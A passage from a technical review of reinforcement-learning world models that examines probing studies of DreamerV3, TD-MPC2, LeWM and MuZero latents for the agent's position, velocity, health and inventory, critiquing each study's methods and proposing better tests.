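Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider retrained the pixel-based models on CartPole to test whether missing velocity information causes the problem. In one version, they used a small network to turn the true velocities of the cart and pole into 16 numbers, then combined these with the image features before the encoder's final output. In another, they gave TD-MPC2 and LeWM one frame instead of three.

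The single-frame errors of about 130% mean the probe did worse than the shuffled-label control. This can happen when a probe fits noise in the training data and its predictions vary widely without tracking the true velocities. For example, if the predictions and true velocities are independent and normally distributed with the same mean, and the predictions' standard deviation is about 83% of the velocities', the average error is about 130% of the error from always guessing the mean ($\sqrt{1 + 0.83^2} \approx 1.30$).

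Supplying the true velocity reduced the error to 1–2% for both models, whether they received one frame or three. This mainly confirms that the intervention worked, because the probe was recovering a number the encoder had just received.

LeWM's score of 10.16% doesn't show that its encoder represents velocity. The encoder processes each frame separately, so unless velocity is supplied, a single latent can't contain more information about velocity than a single image does. For pixel-based LeWM, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also used a probe that receives three consecutive latents. This probe can compute velocity itself by comparing the positions encoded in the latents. LeWM's predictor also receives several latents, so the information is available to the model. TD-MPC2's encoder receives the three frames together, so its latent can contain velocity directly.

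DreamerV3's error fell only from 9.51% to 8.06% when the researchers supplied velocity. They suggest this could be partly because the velocity reaches the posterior but not the prior. The representation loss then pulls the posterior towards the prior's prediction, which was made without the supplied velocity, and this may reduce how much the latent uses the velocity. They did not test this explanation.

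Another possible reason is that the intervention adds velocity to the encoder's input, but the paper does not describe an added loss for reconstructing it. Without one, training may do little to make DreamerV3 encode velocity more precisely than image prediction requires. The state-trained DreamerV3 has to reconstruct its input, including the velocities, and its error is only 2.28%. This comparison fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the state-trained model also doesn't have to interpret images.

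### Why velocity is only part of the problem

Better velocity information improved LeWM's control of CartPole only slightly. With three frames, supplying the true velocity raised its task score from 151 to 178, while the version trained on states scored 757. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore tested a second difference between states and images. An image is a complicated nonlinear function of the state, even when it contains the same information.

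They transformed the CartPole state with the same kind of invertible function as in their probing demonstration, using up to three layers, and retrained the models on the result. A one-layer function is linear, because the nonlinear steps come between layers. With one layer, LeWM's position error was about 0.5% and it still solved the task. With two layers, which add the first nonlinear step, the error exceeded 1.5% and LeWM failed. The pixel-based LeWM also fails, with a position error slightly above 1%.

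The input still contained everything LeWM needed, but training produced a less precise encoding of it. The 1.5% error is still small, about 6 mm by the rough conversion above, and seems unlikely to have made the task impossible on its own. LeWM's predictions of future latents also became less accurate, which probably matters more.

Schmidt and colleagues locate part of the velocity problem in the predictor. A standard predictor computes the next latent from scratch, while their world2vec model computes a rate of change and adds it to the current latent:

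$$\hat z_{t+1} = z_t + \Delta t\,\hat f(z_t, a_t)$$

They argue that predicting a change in this way counteracts the failure to model velocity. They tested this with 32-dimensional latents and 20-step training sequences, measuring how well a nonlinear probe recovered the full state. Averaged over Pendulum, Reacher and CartPole, R² rose from 0.39 to 0.93 in the version of world2vec with a contrastive loss, which pushes the latents of different observations apart. In the version with LeWM's Gaussian loss term, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77.

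These improvements are large, but the scores combine positions and velocities, so they don't show that velocity was what improved. On CartPole, the state also remained hard to decode from the Gaussian version's latents. R² was 0.38–0.39 whether training used sequences of 1 step or 40, even though the latents became much easier to predict over the longer sequences.

In the same paper, Schmidt and colleagues trained each of the original models with four seeds and fitted the best linear map from one run's latents to another's. On average, the map explained 99.5% of the variance for LeWM, 87.5% for TD-MPC2 and 43.4% for DreamerV3. Much of DreamerV3's latent space therefore differs in organisation between runs, even though nonlinear probes can recover position from it with little error. A probe fitted to one DreamerV3 run may not work on another, even after a linear adjustment.

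### What counts as the agent's body

The average errors above cover every variable in the simulator's state, but not all of these variables describe the agent's body:

| Task | Parts the motors drive directly | Parts that move only through them | Outside the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Rod angle and angular velocity | – | – |
| CartPole | Cart position and velocity | Pole angle and angular velocity | – |
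| Reacher | Two joint angles and two joint velocities | – | Target, included as its offset from the fingertip |

Pendulum is the clearest case because the motor turns the only moving object. CartPole's motor pushes the cart, and the pole moves only in response to the cart and gravity. For an idealised pole with all its mass at the tip, length $\ell$ and angle $\theta$ from upright, the equation is

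$$\ell\,\ddot\theta = g\sin\theta - \ddot x\cos\theta$$

where $\ddot x$ is the cart's acceleration. The motor affects the pole only through the last term, and that effect vanishes when the pole is horizontal.

In CartPole, the agent's body is just the cart if the body is defined as what the motor drives. A broader definition includes every controllable factor, meaning every variable whose next value depends on the action, so it also covers the pole. This is too broad for most purposes, since it would also include a ball that a player has just kicked. Under the narrower definition, CartPole's average velocity errors combine the error for the agent's own velocity with the error for the attached pole. An average of 10% could come from equal errors on both, or from a small error for the cart and a large one for the pole.

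In Reacher, the offset is the target's position minus the fingertip's, so it changes whenever the arm moves, even though the target stays still. The offset also does not determine the joint angles, because the elbow can bend either way with the fingertip in the same place. A model could therefore encode the offset well but the joint angles badly, or encode the joint angles well but the target's position badly. An average over all position variables would not distinguish these cases.

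Push-T separates the two more cleanly, because the agent and the T-shaped block it pushes are distinct objects. Maes and colleagues probed LeWM for both and measured the correlation between the predicted and true values:

| Variable | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's location | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| Block's location | 0.986 | 0.999 |
| Block's angle | 0.902 | 0.990 |

The probes recovered the agent's location slightly less well than the block's. LeWM's encoder receives images but no actions, so its input does not identify which object the agent controls. The linear probe recovered both locations well, and the nonlinear probe improved on it most for the block's angle.

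Angles can be harder for a linear probe to decode because of their geometry in the latent space. When Schmidt and colleagues plotted world2vec's latents for Reacher, the latents formed a closed loop for the first joint, which can turn through a full circle, and a line for the second, which has a limited range. A linear probe can read a position along a line directly, but on a loop it can recover only the sine and cosine of the angle.

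Fu and colleagues also used linear probes in simulated tasks where a robot arm handles objects. They probed for the arm's state, the objects' state and indicators of the goal, and they report that the probes recovered these variables more accurately from their model's latents than from those of the comparison models. However, every model received the arm's sensor readings as input, and their own model also had a loss that aligned part of its latent with those readings. A high score for the arm could therefore reflect little more than copying. This concern doesn't apply to the objects, because the models had to infer their state from the images.

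## Map position, health and inventory in survival games

In the control tasks above, every image shows where the body is. Survival games often use an egocentric view instead, which doesn't show the player's map position. One example is Crafter, a small two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced it to test many abilities in a single environment.

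### What Crafter shows the player

Each episode takes place in a newly generated world of 64 by 64 cells, with grassland, forests, lakes, mountains and caves. The agent receives only a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. Most of the image is a view from above, centred on the player, that covers 9 cells from west to east and 7 from north to south, about 1.5% of the map.

Below this view, the image shows the player's health, food, water and rest levels, and the materials and tools the player has collected. Food, water and rest fall over time, and the player restores them by eating, drinking and sleeping. If any of these three reaches zero, the player starts to lose health. Monsters also cause damage, and the episode ends when health runs out or after 10,000 steps. The agent earns 1 point the first time it unlocks each of 22 achievements in an episode, such as collecting wood. It also gains 0.1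 for each point of health recovered and loses 0.1 for each point lost.

A model can therefore read the resources off a single image, but it has to work out map position by adding up its own moves. *On Path Integration of Grid Cells* (2020) is one paper on this process, called path integration, which lets an animal or a model infer its position even in darkness. On Crafter's grid, the sum of displacements given earlier becomes

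$$p_t = p_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{t} m_i\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the one-cell step that the action commands (zero for actions other than moving). The factor $m_i$ is 1 if the player really moved and 0 if something blocked the way, since a move only works onto flat ground. The image supplies $m_i$, because the scenery shifts by one cell after a successful move. Positions are whole numbers here, so errors don't build up as long as the model recognises every shift. That is harder at night, when the view becomes restricted and noisy.

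The decoded position can be ambiguous when the agent's starting point is unknown. *Neural Predictive Belief Representations* (2018) shows this in a three-dimensional environment with two parallel hallways. The agent starts in one of them at random, and the position decoded from its memory fits both hallways until the agent is near the exit and can see out.

### Probing DreamerV3 for coordinates

Nonaka, Imadate and Ogawa, in *Investigating the Understanding of Spatio-temporal Information in World Models*, trained DreamerV3 on Crafter and probed it for the player's coordinates. The work is a four-page University of Tokyo course project, not a peer-reviewed paper. They collected 9,712 samples, each with an image, the player's coordinates and a time value, and recorded the deterministic state $h$ and the stochastic state $z$. They fitted ridge regressions and small MLPs on a random 80% of the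 samples and tested them on the rest.

| Training point | Part of the latent | R², ridge | R², MLP | Typical error, ridge (cells) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Deterministic $h$ | −0.0004 | −0.0010 | 11.6 |
| 1.1 | Stochastic $z$ | 0.22 | 0.23 | 10.3 |
| 1.6 | Deterministic $h$ | −0.0034 | −0.0049 | 12.3 |
| 1.6 | Stochastic $z$ | 0.23 | 0.24 | 10.8 |

At the earlier training point, the probe on the stochastic state has a root-mean-square error of 10.3 cells, compared with 11.6 for a probe that has learned nothing. That is an improvement of 1.3 cells on a map 64 cells wide. The player's view reaches only 3 or 4 cells in each direction, so the decoded position is usually off the screen.

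The probes did no better on time, with R² between −0.026 and 0.006. Nonaka and colleagues conclude that world models fail to store representations of space and time that probes can consistently reconstruct. Their tables don't support their other claim, that MLPs improved the scores of the deterministic state, which they take as a sign that this state encodes the information nonlinearly. For position, the MLP's score is slightly lower at both training points. For time, one score rises by about 0.0001 and the other falls by about 0.002. All of these scores are effectively zero.

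The amount of training is also unclear. The tables label the two training points "1.1" and "1.6" without a unit, while the text gives a total of 16 million steps. The "1.6" could mean 1.6 million or 1.6 × 10⁷, and only the second matches the text. Both exceed Crafter's standard budget of 1 million steps, so the low scores are probably not due to too little training.

### Was the memory missing?

A more likely reason is how the images entered the model. Nonaka and colleagues describe passing "randomly sampled image vectors" through DreamerV3. If each image went in alone, after a reset, the deterministic state $h$ could not contain any information about it, because the current image affects only $z_t$. Every image would then have the same $h$, and a probe on a constant vector can only predict the training mean.

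Such a probe should have an R² just below zero. With 7,770 training samples and 1,942 test samples, the expected value is about −0.0006:

$$\mathbb E[R^2] \approx -\Big(\frac{1}{7770} + \frac{1}{1942}\Big)$$

At the earlier training point, the ridge regression scores from the deterministic state were −0.00065 for the horizontal coordinate and −0.00006 for the vertical one. The horizontal score at the later training point was −0.0059, lower than chance would usually produce, so the vectors may have differed a little.

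This is an inference, since the project does not describe how the memory was initialised, but two other details support it. First, the probing data consisted of images taken 100 steps apart, and the description mentions no actions, so this data alone would not have been enough to rebuild the memory. Second, Dreamer trains $h$ to predict $z$, and one move shifts the view by at most one cell. An $h$ with its normal history should therefore already contain most of what $z$ contains about the surroundings, and a probe that gets 0.22 from $z$ should get something from $h$ as well.

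On this reading, the project measured how much a single image reveals about the player's coordinates. Even the 0.22 may be an overestimate, because the random split can put frames from the same episode in both the training and test sets. A probe could learn what particular places in one world look like, which wouldn't help in a new one.

The result for time may have a different flaw. Nonaka and colleagues call the target "elapsed time" in one place and "episode count" in another, and the probe's errors are a clue to which it was. When R² is about zero, the errors mostly reflect the spread of the target. The mean absolute error was 65.9 and the root-mean-square error 75.6, a ratio of 0.87. Values spread evenly over a range give a ratio of 0.866, and the range would have to be about 260 wide to produce errors of this size.

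Time since the start of an episode should take low values more often than high ones, because some players die early. A counter that goes up by one with each new episode would have evenly spread values. If the target was such a counter, no model could have encoded it, because nothing in the game would reveal it.

This project does not establish whether DreamerV3 tracks its position in Crafter. A repeat would have to run each episode in order with its real actions, keep whole episodes out of the training set, and include the control probe on past actions.

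### Mazes with the memory intact

In *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*, Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner (2022) ran Dreamer's world model through whole episodes. In their benchmark, Memory Maze, the agent must repeatedly find coloured objects in randomly generated mazes that it sees in first person. They trained DreamerV2's world model on 29,000 recorded episodes of 1,000 steps each, then used a four-layer MLP probe to predict where each object lay relative to the agent, including objects that had long been out of sight.

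They scored the second half of each episode, when the agent had had time to explore. The table gives the mean squared error, with an approximate R² in brackets, calculated by dividing each error by that of the constant guess:

| What the probe reads | 9×9 maze | 15×15 maze |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (constant guess) | 23.9 (0) | 64.8 (0) |
| Current image only | 17.2 (0.28) | 56.2 (0.13) |
| Dreamer, memory reset for each training sequence | 8.3 (0.65) | 39.5 (0.39) |
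| Dreamer, memory carried over during training | 6.2 (0.74) | 33.8 (0.48) |
| Network trained directly on the locations | 0.3 (0.99) | 9.2 (0.86) |

A model can locate an out-of-sight object after walking around several corners only if it has some record of how it has moved since it last saw that object. Dreamer's latents therefore seem to contain at least a rough record of the agent's movement relative to things it has seen. This record is much better in the small maze than in the large one, but in both it is much worse than that of a similar network trained for the purpose.

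This still doesn't measure the agent's own map position. Pasukonis and colleagues gave the probe the agent's true position and direction as extra inputs, because another of their probes had to draw the maze's walls in global coordinates, which first-person images don't reveal. The extra inputs could also help the probe locate objects, because if the latent stores a map, the probe can subtract the agent's position from an object's position on it. But the model would still have needed a rough estimate of the agent's position when it placed the object on that map.

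The result depends on training, at least for the walls, where a probe on a randomly initialised version of the model did only marginally better than a constant guess. *Facing Off World Model Backbones* (2023) repeats the object test with an implementation based on DreamerV3 and reports similar errors of 5.4 and 32.6. Replacing the recurrent network with S5, another type of sequence model, reduced the errors to 1.8 and 25.3, so a world model can remember more from these images than Dreamer does.

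Standard training also leaves out location information that would help the agent. When Pasukonis and colleagues added the object-location error to the training loss of a Dreamer agent, its average score rose from 31.4 to 44.5 in the 11×11 maze and from 5.6 to 14.7 in the 15×15 maze. The gain in the 9×9 maze was small because the agent already played almost perfectly there.

### A navigation agent without a world model

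*Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL* (2019) describes how to decode position and orientation from the memory of an agent that sees its surroundings in first person. An agent's memory can also gain information about motion without a world model. In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (2025), Janny, Poirier and colleagues studied a robot that learned to navigate by trial and error, without being trained to predict future observations. They fitted linear probes to its recurrent memory to predict its position over the next 20 steps, or about 6 seconds.

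In buildings the probe had not seen in training, the average error was 0.77 m. It fell to 0.44 m when the probe also received the goal and the action taken just before the moment it had to predict. That action is in the future, so the lower error partly reflects information the memory did not have to contain.

Janny and colleagues take these errors as evidence that the agent has learned how its body moves and has a short-term plan. However, the robot receives estimates of its position and velocity at every step from its wheel sensors and a localisation system, so it never has to work out its position from images and actions alone, as Dreamer would in Crafter. The comparison still shows that being able to decode an agent's motion doesn't prove that the agent has a Dreamer-style world model.

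### Health, food and inventory

No published study appears to decode health, hunger or inventory from Dreamer's latents in Crafter, and probably none does in Minecraft either. The available evidence is indirect.

Dreamer's training encourages it to encode health because the number is part of the image it must reconstruct, changes in health affect the reward, and the episode ends when health reaches zero. Food and water affect the reward mainly through health, but they are also on the screen. The display is small, though. If its symbols are as large as the map's cells, each covers about 7 by 7 pixels, or 1.2% of the image, and changing a 4 to a 5 alters only some of those pixels. Getting the exact number right therefore reduces the image loss only slightly.

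The behaviour of trained agents is also weak evidence that their latent states encode health and inventory. Hafner found that, over 1 million steps of training, DreamerV2 drank water in 80.0% of episodes and made a wooden pickaxe in 59.6%, compared with 9.3% and 0.3% for random play. But an agent could drink whenever it passes a lake, thirsty or not. It could also try to make a pickaxe whenever it stands near a table, because an attempt without enough wood has no effect.

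An ordinary probe wouldn't add much, because even if it recovered health from an encoded latent, the model might just have copied the value from the current image or, in Minecraft, from its numerical inputs.

### Hiding the display

A better test hides the display and checks whether the latent still tracks the quantity. The researcher runs the trained model from the start of an episode, covers the display at step $t_0$, and continues with the rest of the image and the real actions. Crafter makes the true counts available to researchers but not to the agent, so they can compare the probe's estimate $\hat q_t$ with the true quantity $q_t$. A suitable score is

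$$S = 1 - \frac{\sum_{t>t_0} (q_t - \hat q_t)^2}{\sum_{t>t_0} (q_t - q_{t_0})^2}$$

A probe that repeats the last number displayed scores 0. A positive score means the estimate has since moved in the right direction.

A step counter alone could also get a positive score for food and water, so the test should focus on episodes in which the player eats or drinks while the display is hidden.

Inventory is a cleaner case because it changes only when an event occurs. Crafter uses the same action for chopping wood, drinking and hitting a zombie. The actions alone don't show whether the player has gained wood, so a model that keeps the correct count must also use observations of what is in front of the player.

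A failure would be harder to interpret, because a model that has seen the display in every training image might produce an unreliable latent when the display disappears, regardless of what it normally stores. Researchers could train another DreamerV3 on episodes in which the display sometimes vanishes. But that training would itself reward the model for keeping count, because it would have to reconstruct the correct numbers when the display came back. A success would then show that the architecture can learn to keep count, but not that standard DreamerV3 does so.

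A researcher could also run a version of this test without altering the images. Dreamer computes $h_t$ before it receives the current image, so the researcher could probe $h_t$ at the step when the player's wood goes from 3 to 4, while the last image the model received still showed a 3. If the probe recovers a 4, the model has predicted the new count from the action and the scene. This covers only one step, but it tests the standard model on the kind of images it was trained on.

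## What MuZero's latents keep of the agent's state

Dreamer is trained to reconstruct the screen, including the health display, whereas MuZero is trained only to predict rewards, policies and values. Any information about the agent's position in MuZero's latents therefore has to come from learning those predictions. No published study appears to have fitted a probe to the frozen latents of MuZero, or of its more data-efficient variant EfficientZero, to recover the agent's position. The available evidence is less direct and consists of plots of a very small latent space, decoders trained together with the model, and errors in predicted rewards.

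### MountainCar in four numbers

*Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) was the first study to examine MuZero's latent space. It used MountainCar, a task in which a car in a valley has an engine too weak to drive straight up to the goal, so it has to roll back and forth to gather speed. The car's true state consists of its position and velocity, and the model received both directly instead of an image. The study therefore tests whether the latent keeps the car's state, but not whether MuZero could have inferred that state from pixels.

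After training, de Vries and colleagues passed the whole range of positions and velocities through the representation function. They plotted the resulting four-number latents in three dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data varies most. They had marked the original states with vertical stripes, which reappeared in the latent space on a curved sheet, stretched in some places and compressed in others. PCA is linear, so it can flatten a shape but can't bend it. They conclude that MuZero recovers the state space "to a large extent", although its loss has no term for position or velocity.

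MuZero stretches the latent space according to the values of the states. In MountainCar, two states that are close together in the true state space can have very different values. A car climbing towards the goal with just enough speed arrives within a few steps, while a slightly slower one rolls back and needs another swing. De Vries and colleagues found low-value states at one end of the latent space and high-value states at the other. They describe it as a space in which states lie close together if the car can get quickly from one to the other.

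Velocity would probably be easier for a probe to decode where a small difference in it decides the outcome than where it doesn't matter, and an average R² would hide this. But the study reports no R², and "to a large extent" is a judgement made by eye. The drawings also show the latents before training, all in one small region. A probe rescales its inputs, so it might have decoded the car's position even from these untrained latents.

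### The effect of min-max normalisation

Part of the sheet's shape has nothing to do with learning. MuZero rescales every latent, encoded or unrolled, so that its smallest number becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1:

$$z_{\text{scaled}} = \frac{z - \min(z)}{\max(z) - \min(z)}$$

Rescaling to the range 0 to 1 turns both (1, 2, 3, 5) and (2, 4, 6, 10) into (0, 0.25, 0.5, 1). If the network stored the car's speed only in the overall size of its raw outputs, this step would erase it. To preserve speed, the network has to store it in the relative spacing of the numbers.

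In a latent of four numbers, fixing one at 0 and another at 1 leaves only two free to vary, whereas losing two from a latent with thousands of numbers makes almost no difference. De Vries and colleagues found that values piled up at 0 and 1 in all four dimensions, and they suggest that this reduces the latent's degrees of freedom. The four-number latents would therefore lie on a two-dimensional surface whatever the network had learned. The separation of the stripes on that surface is informative, because it means that different positions and velocities mostly received different latents.

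### Why predicting rewards can preserve velocity

*Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a result like this. Tian, Zhang and colleagues study systems with linear dynamics, random noise and quadratic costs (a cost is a negative reward). They prove that a simplified MuZero-style method, which learns only by predicting accumulated costs, finds a nearly optimal controller given enough data.

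A small example shows how velocity gets in. Suppose the cost at each step is the square of the position $p$, and velocity $v$ costs nothing. Without noise or motor commands, the next position is $p_t + v_t \Delta t$, and the cost over two steps is

$$p_t^2 + (p_t + v_t\,\Delta t)^2$$

The second term contains the velocity. A latent that holds only the position isn't enough to predict this sum, because a car moving away from zero will incur a higher cost than one moving towards it. The proof assumes that every part of the state eventually affects the cost. In MountainCar, position and velocity both do, since they affect how long the car takes to reach the goal. A score counter that changes nothing later in the game doesn't, so the theorem doesn't imply that the latent will contain it.

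### Encoded and unrolled latents drift apart

De Vries and colleagues then took one successful run and computed its latents in two ways. In the notation introduced earlier, $z_t^k$ is the latent encoded at time $t$ and unrolled for $k$ steps, so the two paths are

$$z_0^0,\ z_1^0,\ z_2^0,\ \dots \qquad\text{and}\qquad z_0^0,\ z_0^1,\ z_0^2,\ \dots$$

The first path encodes each real state separately. The second encodes only the starting state, then applies the dynamics function to the actions the car took. Both start at the same point and describe the same car at the same moments, but the second, unrolled path moved away into a different region of the latent space. De Vries and colleagues saw this repeatedly in different experiments and attribute it to the missing loss term. *Self-Consistent Models and Values* (2021) notes that Muesli, a related agent, also lacks this term.

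The separation doesn't prove that the unrolled latents have lost the car's position. Tian and colleagues show how a model can keep all the information and still store it differently. In their setting the predicted cost depends on the squared length of the latent, and a rotation $S$ leaves that length unchanged:

$$\lVert Sz \rVert^2 = z^\top S^\top S z = \lVert z \rVert^2$$

An encoded latent could therefore store the car as $(p, v)$ and an unrolled one as $(v, -p)$, and both would predict the same cost. Their method looks only one step ahead, so they fit an extra matrix to align the two coordinate systems. They write that MuZero avoids the problem by predicting several steps ahead. But de Vries and colleagues trained their MountainCar agents with three unrolled steps, and the paths still diverged. One possible reason is that the theory assumes linear dynamics, with a single matrix that applies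 everywhere, while a neural network can learn different rules for the regions of encoded and unrolled latents.

For this reason, a probe fitted to encoded latents could fail on unrolled latents that still contain the position. Researchers could check this by fitting a second probe to the unrolled latents alone. If it succeeds, the unrolled latents hold the position in a different form from the encoded ones. If both this probe and a nonlinear one fail, the unrolled latents probably no longer contain the position.

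### Two penalties

De Vries and colleagues tried two additions to the loss to keep the paths together. With $d$ for a decoder network and $o$ for the observation, they are:

$$L_{\text{contrastive}} = \sum_k \lVert h_\theta(o_{t+k+1}) - z_t^{k+1} \rVert^2 \qquad L_{\text{decoding}} = \sum_k \lVert o_{t+k+1} - d(z_t^{k+1}) \rVert^2$$

The contrastive penalty pulls each unrolled latent towards the encoded latent of the same moment, though despite its name it doesn't push other latents apart. The decoding penalty requires the unrolled latent to contain enough information to reconstruct the observation. In MountainCar the observation is the car's position and velocity, so this penalty directly trains the model to keep both.

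Judging again from drawings, both penalties brought the two paths closer together, and the contrastive one made them nearly coincide. On CartPole, which standard MuZero solved in about 75% of runs, neither penalty consistently improved performance. On MountainCar, both versions learned faster than standard MuZero over ten repetitions, especially the contrastive one, but all three reached the same final score. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the penalties help most when rewards are rare, as in MountainCar, because the rewards alone then give the model little to learn from.

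They also tested the agents "blindfolded", showing them the true state only at intervals and using unrolled latents in between. All versions still solved MountainCar when they saw the state every 10 steps. At one observation every 200 steps, the maximum length of an episode, only the contrastive version with four-number latents still succeeded. It saw the true state once, at the start, and then had only its own predictions.

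That is the best evidence in the study that unrolled latents can follow the agent's motion, but it comes from a single training run per version. The task also doesn't require precise tracking. The car can get out of the valley by always accelerating in its direction of travel, so the latent mainly has to keep the sign of the velocity. Because the task has no randomness, well-timed actions could also get the car out, even if the latent didn't keep the sign.

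### The agent's sprite in decoded Atari games

Guei and colleagues trained MuZero with a decoder on Go, Gomoku (in which five stones in a row win), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, unrolling the model for five steps during training. They then decoded both latents encoded directly from observations and latents unrolled for 1, 5, 10 or 20 steps, and compared the resulting images with the real observations.

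In the board games, the agent's stones are the closest equivalent to its state. The model receives the agent's stones and the opponent's in separate input channels, so it doesn't have to infer which are which. The decoded boards stayed accurate for short unrolls but were blurry by 20 steps.

The Atari pictures were worse, particularly for small moving objects. In Breakout, the paddle and the bricks could blur as the unroll lengthened. In Ms. Pacman, the decoder couldn't clearly draw any moving object, including the agent's own character, Pacman, even from encoded latents. Unrolling could also blur Pacman and the ghosts. In Pong, Guei and colleagues mention that the ball could blur but don't mention the paddles. The on-screen score tended to blur after unrolling in all three games.

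A blurred paddle means that the decoder couldn't determine the paddle's position, either because the latent had lost it or because the decoder failed to extract it. The blur comes from training on squared error. If the paddle is equally likely to be in two places, the decoder's best picture is two half-bright paddles.

The second explanation fits the ball in Breakout. The decoder couldn't draw the ball even from encoded latents, yet the agent averaged about 359 points, which is hard to do without information about where the ball is. The policy and value networks receive only the latent, so the ball's position was very probably in it, in a form the decoder had not learned to use. The same could be true of a blurred paddle or Pacman.

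Guei and colleagues also used PCA to plot the decoded images of whole games as paths. In the board games, these paths matched the real ones even when the model unrolled every step from the first move. In Atari, only the paths from five-step unrolls stayed aligned. The researchers suggest this is because training never unrolled beyond five steps. But a PCA path of whole images is a poor measure of the agent's position. Breakout's paddle covers about 0.2% of the screen, so the paths could match well even if the decoded paddle were in the wrong place.

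### How the errors grow

To measure the decline, Guei and colleagues took 500 games from late in training and 500 from the beginning, and plotted the error at every time step, both for five-step unrolls and for unrolls from the start of the game. They compared decoded images with real ones, unrolled latents with encoded ones, and the policies and values predicted from each kind of latent. In Atari, they also compared the predicted rewards with those the agent received.

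The errors generally increased with the length of the unroll, and more in Atari than in the board games. They were also larger on games from early in training, which the final model no longer plays. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, however, they levelled off after roughly 100 steps, and some fell during part of the game. In Go and Gomoku they zigzagged because the model predicted the first player's moves better than the second player's.

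None of these measures isolates the agent's body. The image error averages over every pixel, so it has the same bias towards large objects as Dreamer's image loss. Measuring the error for each object, or the distance in pixels between the real and decoded paddles, would reveal more about the agent's own state.

### What the decoder may have added

Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with MuZero, so the model may have stored the paddle's position partly because the decoder needed it. Consistent with this, the decoded pictures in Breakout were mostly wrong when the decoder's loss had a weight of 15 or less, and much better at 25 or more. The consistency loss, which pulls unrolled latents towards encoded ones, made the pictures clearer still.

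*Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) demonstrates this more directly in another type of world model, which learned to predict its next latent state in a game where the player is a bird. When the training loss also included the error of a linear probe, the bird's vertical position, velocity and rotation became easier to decode from the latents.

The poor pictures at low loss weights in the Breakout comparison could also come from an undertrained decoder, even if the latents hold the same information at every weight. Guei and colleagues trained with stochastic gradient descent, in which a larger loss weight also makes the decoder learn in larger steps. Training a new decoder on the frozen latents of each version would distinguish between the two explanations.

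The playing scores don't settle the matter either. In the board games, the versions with a decoder were slightly stronger, at 1,089 Elo in Go and 1,049 in Gomoku against 1,000 for the versions without one. In Atari, as reported earlier, neither version was consistently stronger. Changing the weights of the two extra losses moved the Go rating between 919 and 1,131 with no clear trend, so the 89-point gain is little evidence that the decoder helps. The Atari baseline without a decoder still used the consistency loss, so it isn't standard MuZero.

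The pictures are therefore weak evidence of what the latent contains. A paddle may look sharp because of the decoder, and the latent may still encode a ball that is missing from the picture.

### A frozen-latent probe in a card game

The recent probing studies by Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider and Zhang don't include MuZero. The closest match is *SkyNet* (Haile, 2026), which fitted ridge regressions to frozen MuZero latents in the card game Skyjo. Each player has a grid of 12 cards, mostly face-down at first, and tries to finish with the lowest total. The player has no body or position, but their cards are a kind of resource. Haile compared standard MuZero with SkyNet, a version that also learns to predict the winner and the final ranking and receives a label for the player whose prospects it is estimating. The probes used 44,179 decisions from 150 games.

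| Variable | R², standard MuZero | R², SkyNet |
|---|---|---|
| Number of face-down cards | 0.748 | 0.845 |
| Sum of visible cards | 0.477 | 0.539 |
| Sum of the player's own face-down cards | below 0 | 0.076 |
| Sum of the opponent's face-down cards | below 0 | 0.168 |

The model's input lists the value of every visible card, which is enough to compute their sum exactly, but the linear probe explained only about half of the sum's variance for standard MuZero. The model may have discarded the rest, as value equivalence allows, or encoded it nonlinearly. Haile reports no nonlinear probe that could distinguish the two. Without an untrained network for comparison, it is also unclear how much of the 0.748 is due to training.

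Haile concludes that standard MuZero entirely discards the hidden information that SkyNet keeps traces of. The negative scores are suspicious, however. The average card in a Skyjo deck is worth about 5 points, so the sum of the face-down cards should rise with their number. The probe recovered that number well, which alone should have given it a positive score on the sum. Either the probe generalised badly between rounds of cross-validation or the variable isn't quite what its name suggests.

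### Errors in predicted reward

He and colleagues studied MuZero without a decoder or a consistency loss, so their results avoid the main problem with the decoded pictures. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout. Instead of looking for the agent's state in the latents, they measured how well the model predicted the rewards from a sequence of $h$ actions:

$$\text{error} = \Big| \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k u_t^k \Big|$$

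Here $r$ is the real reward and $u$ is the reward the model predicts. The errors were close to zero over short horizons and grew with each further step. They grew even when the actions came from the agent's current policy and the horizon was within the number of steps used in training (10, 10 and 5 for the three tasks).

He et al. then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two tasks, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences. They also used models saved at one point in training to evaluate policies from other points. Each model was most accurate for the policy saved at the same point, and early models were very inaccurate for later policies in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander.

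How closely these errors reflect mistakes about the agent's own state depends on the reward. In the standard version of Lunar Lander, the reward at each step depends on changes in the lander's distance from the pad, its speed and its tilt. An error in predicted reward there means that the model has mispredicted the lander's motion, at least in the respects that affect reward. In Cart Pole, the agent gets the same reward at every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves the track, so the model can be wrong about the cart's position for a long time without any error in predicted reward. In Breakout, points come from the ball hitting bricks, and the paddle's position seldom affects that within four or five steps.

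For Lunar Lander, the results suggest that MuZero's unrolled latents track the lander less accurately when the agent does something unusual. They don't show whether the error comes from the encoded latent or the dynamics function. Probing both the encoded latent and the dynamics function's output would show this, and could also reveal position errors that don't affect reward.

### Why MuZero plays well with inaccurate latents

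MuZero encodes the real observation again before every move, so an error in the paddle's imagined position can cause one bad decision but doesn't carry over to the next. For each decision, the search only has to rank the available actions correctly.

The search also spends most of its time where the model is reliable. At each point in the tree, it picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(z,a) + c\,\pi_\theta(a \mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1 + N(z,a)}$$

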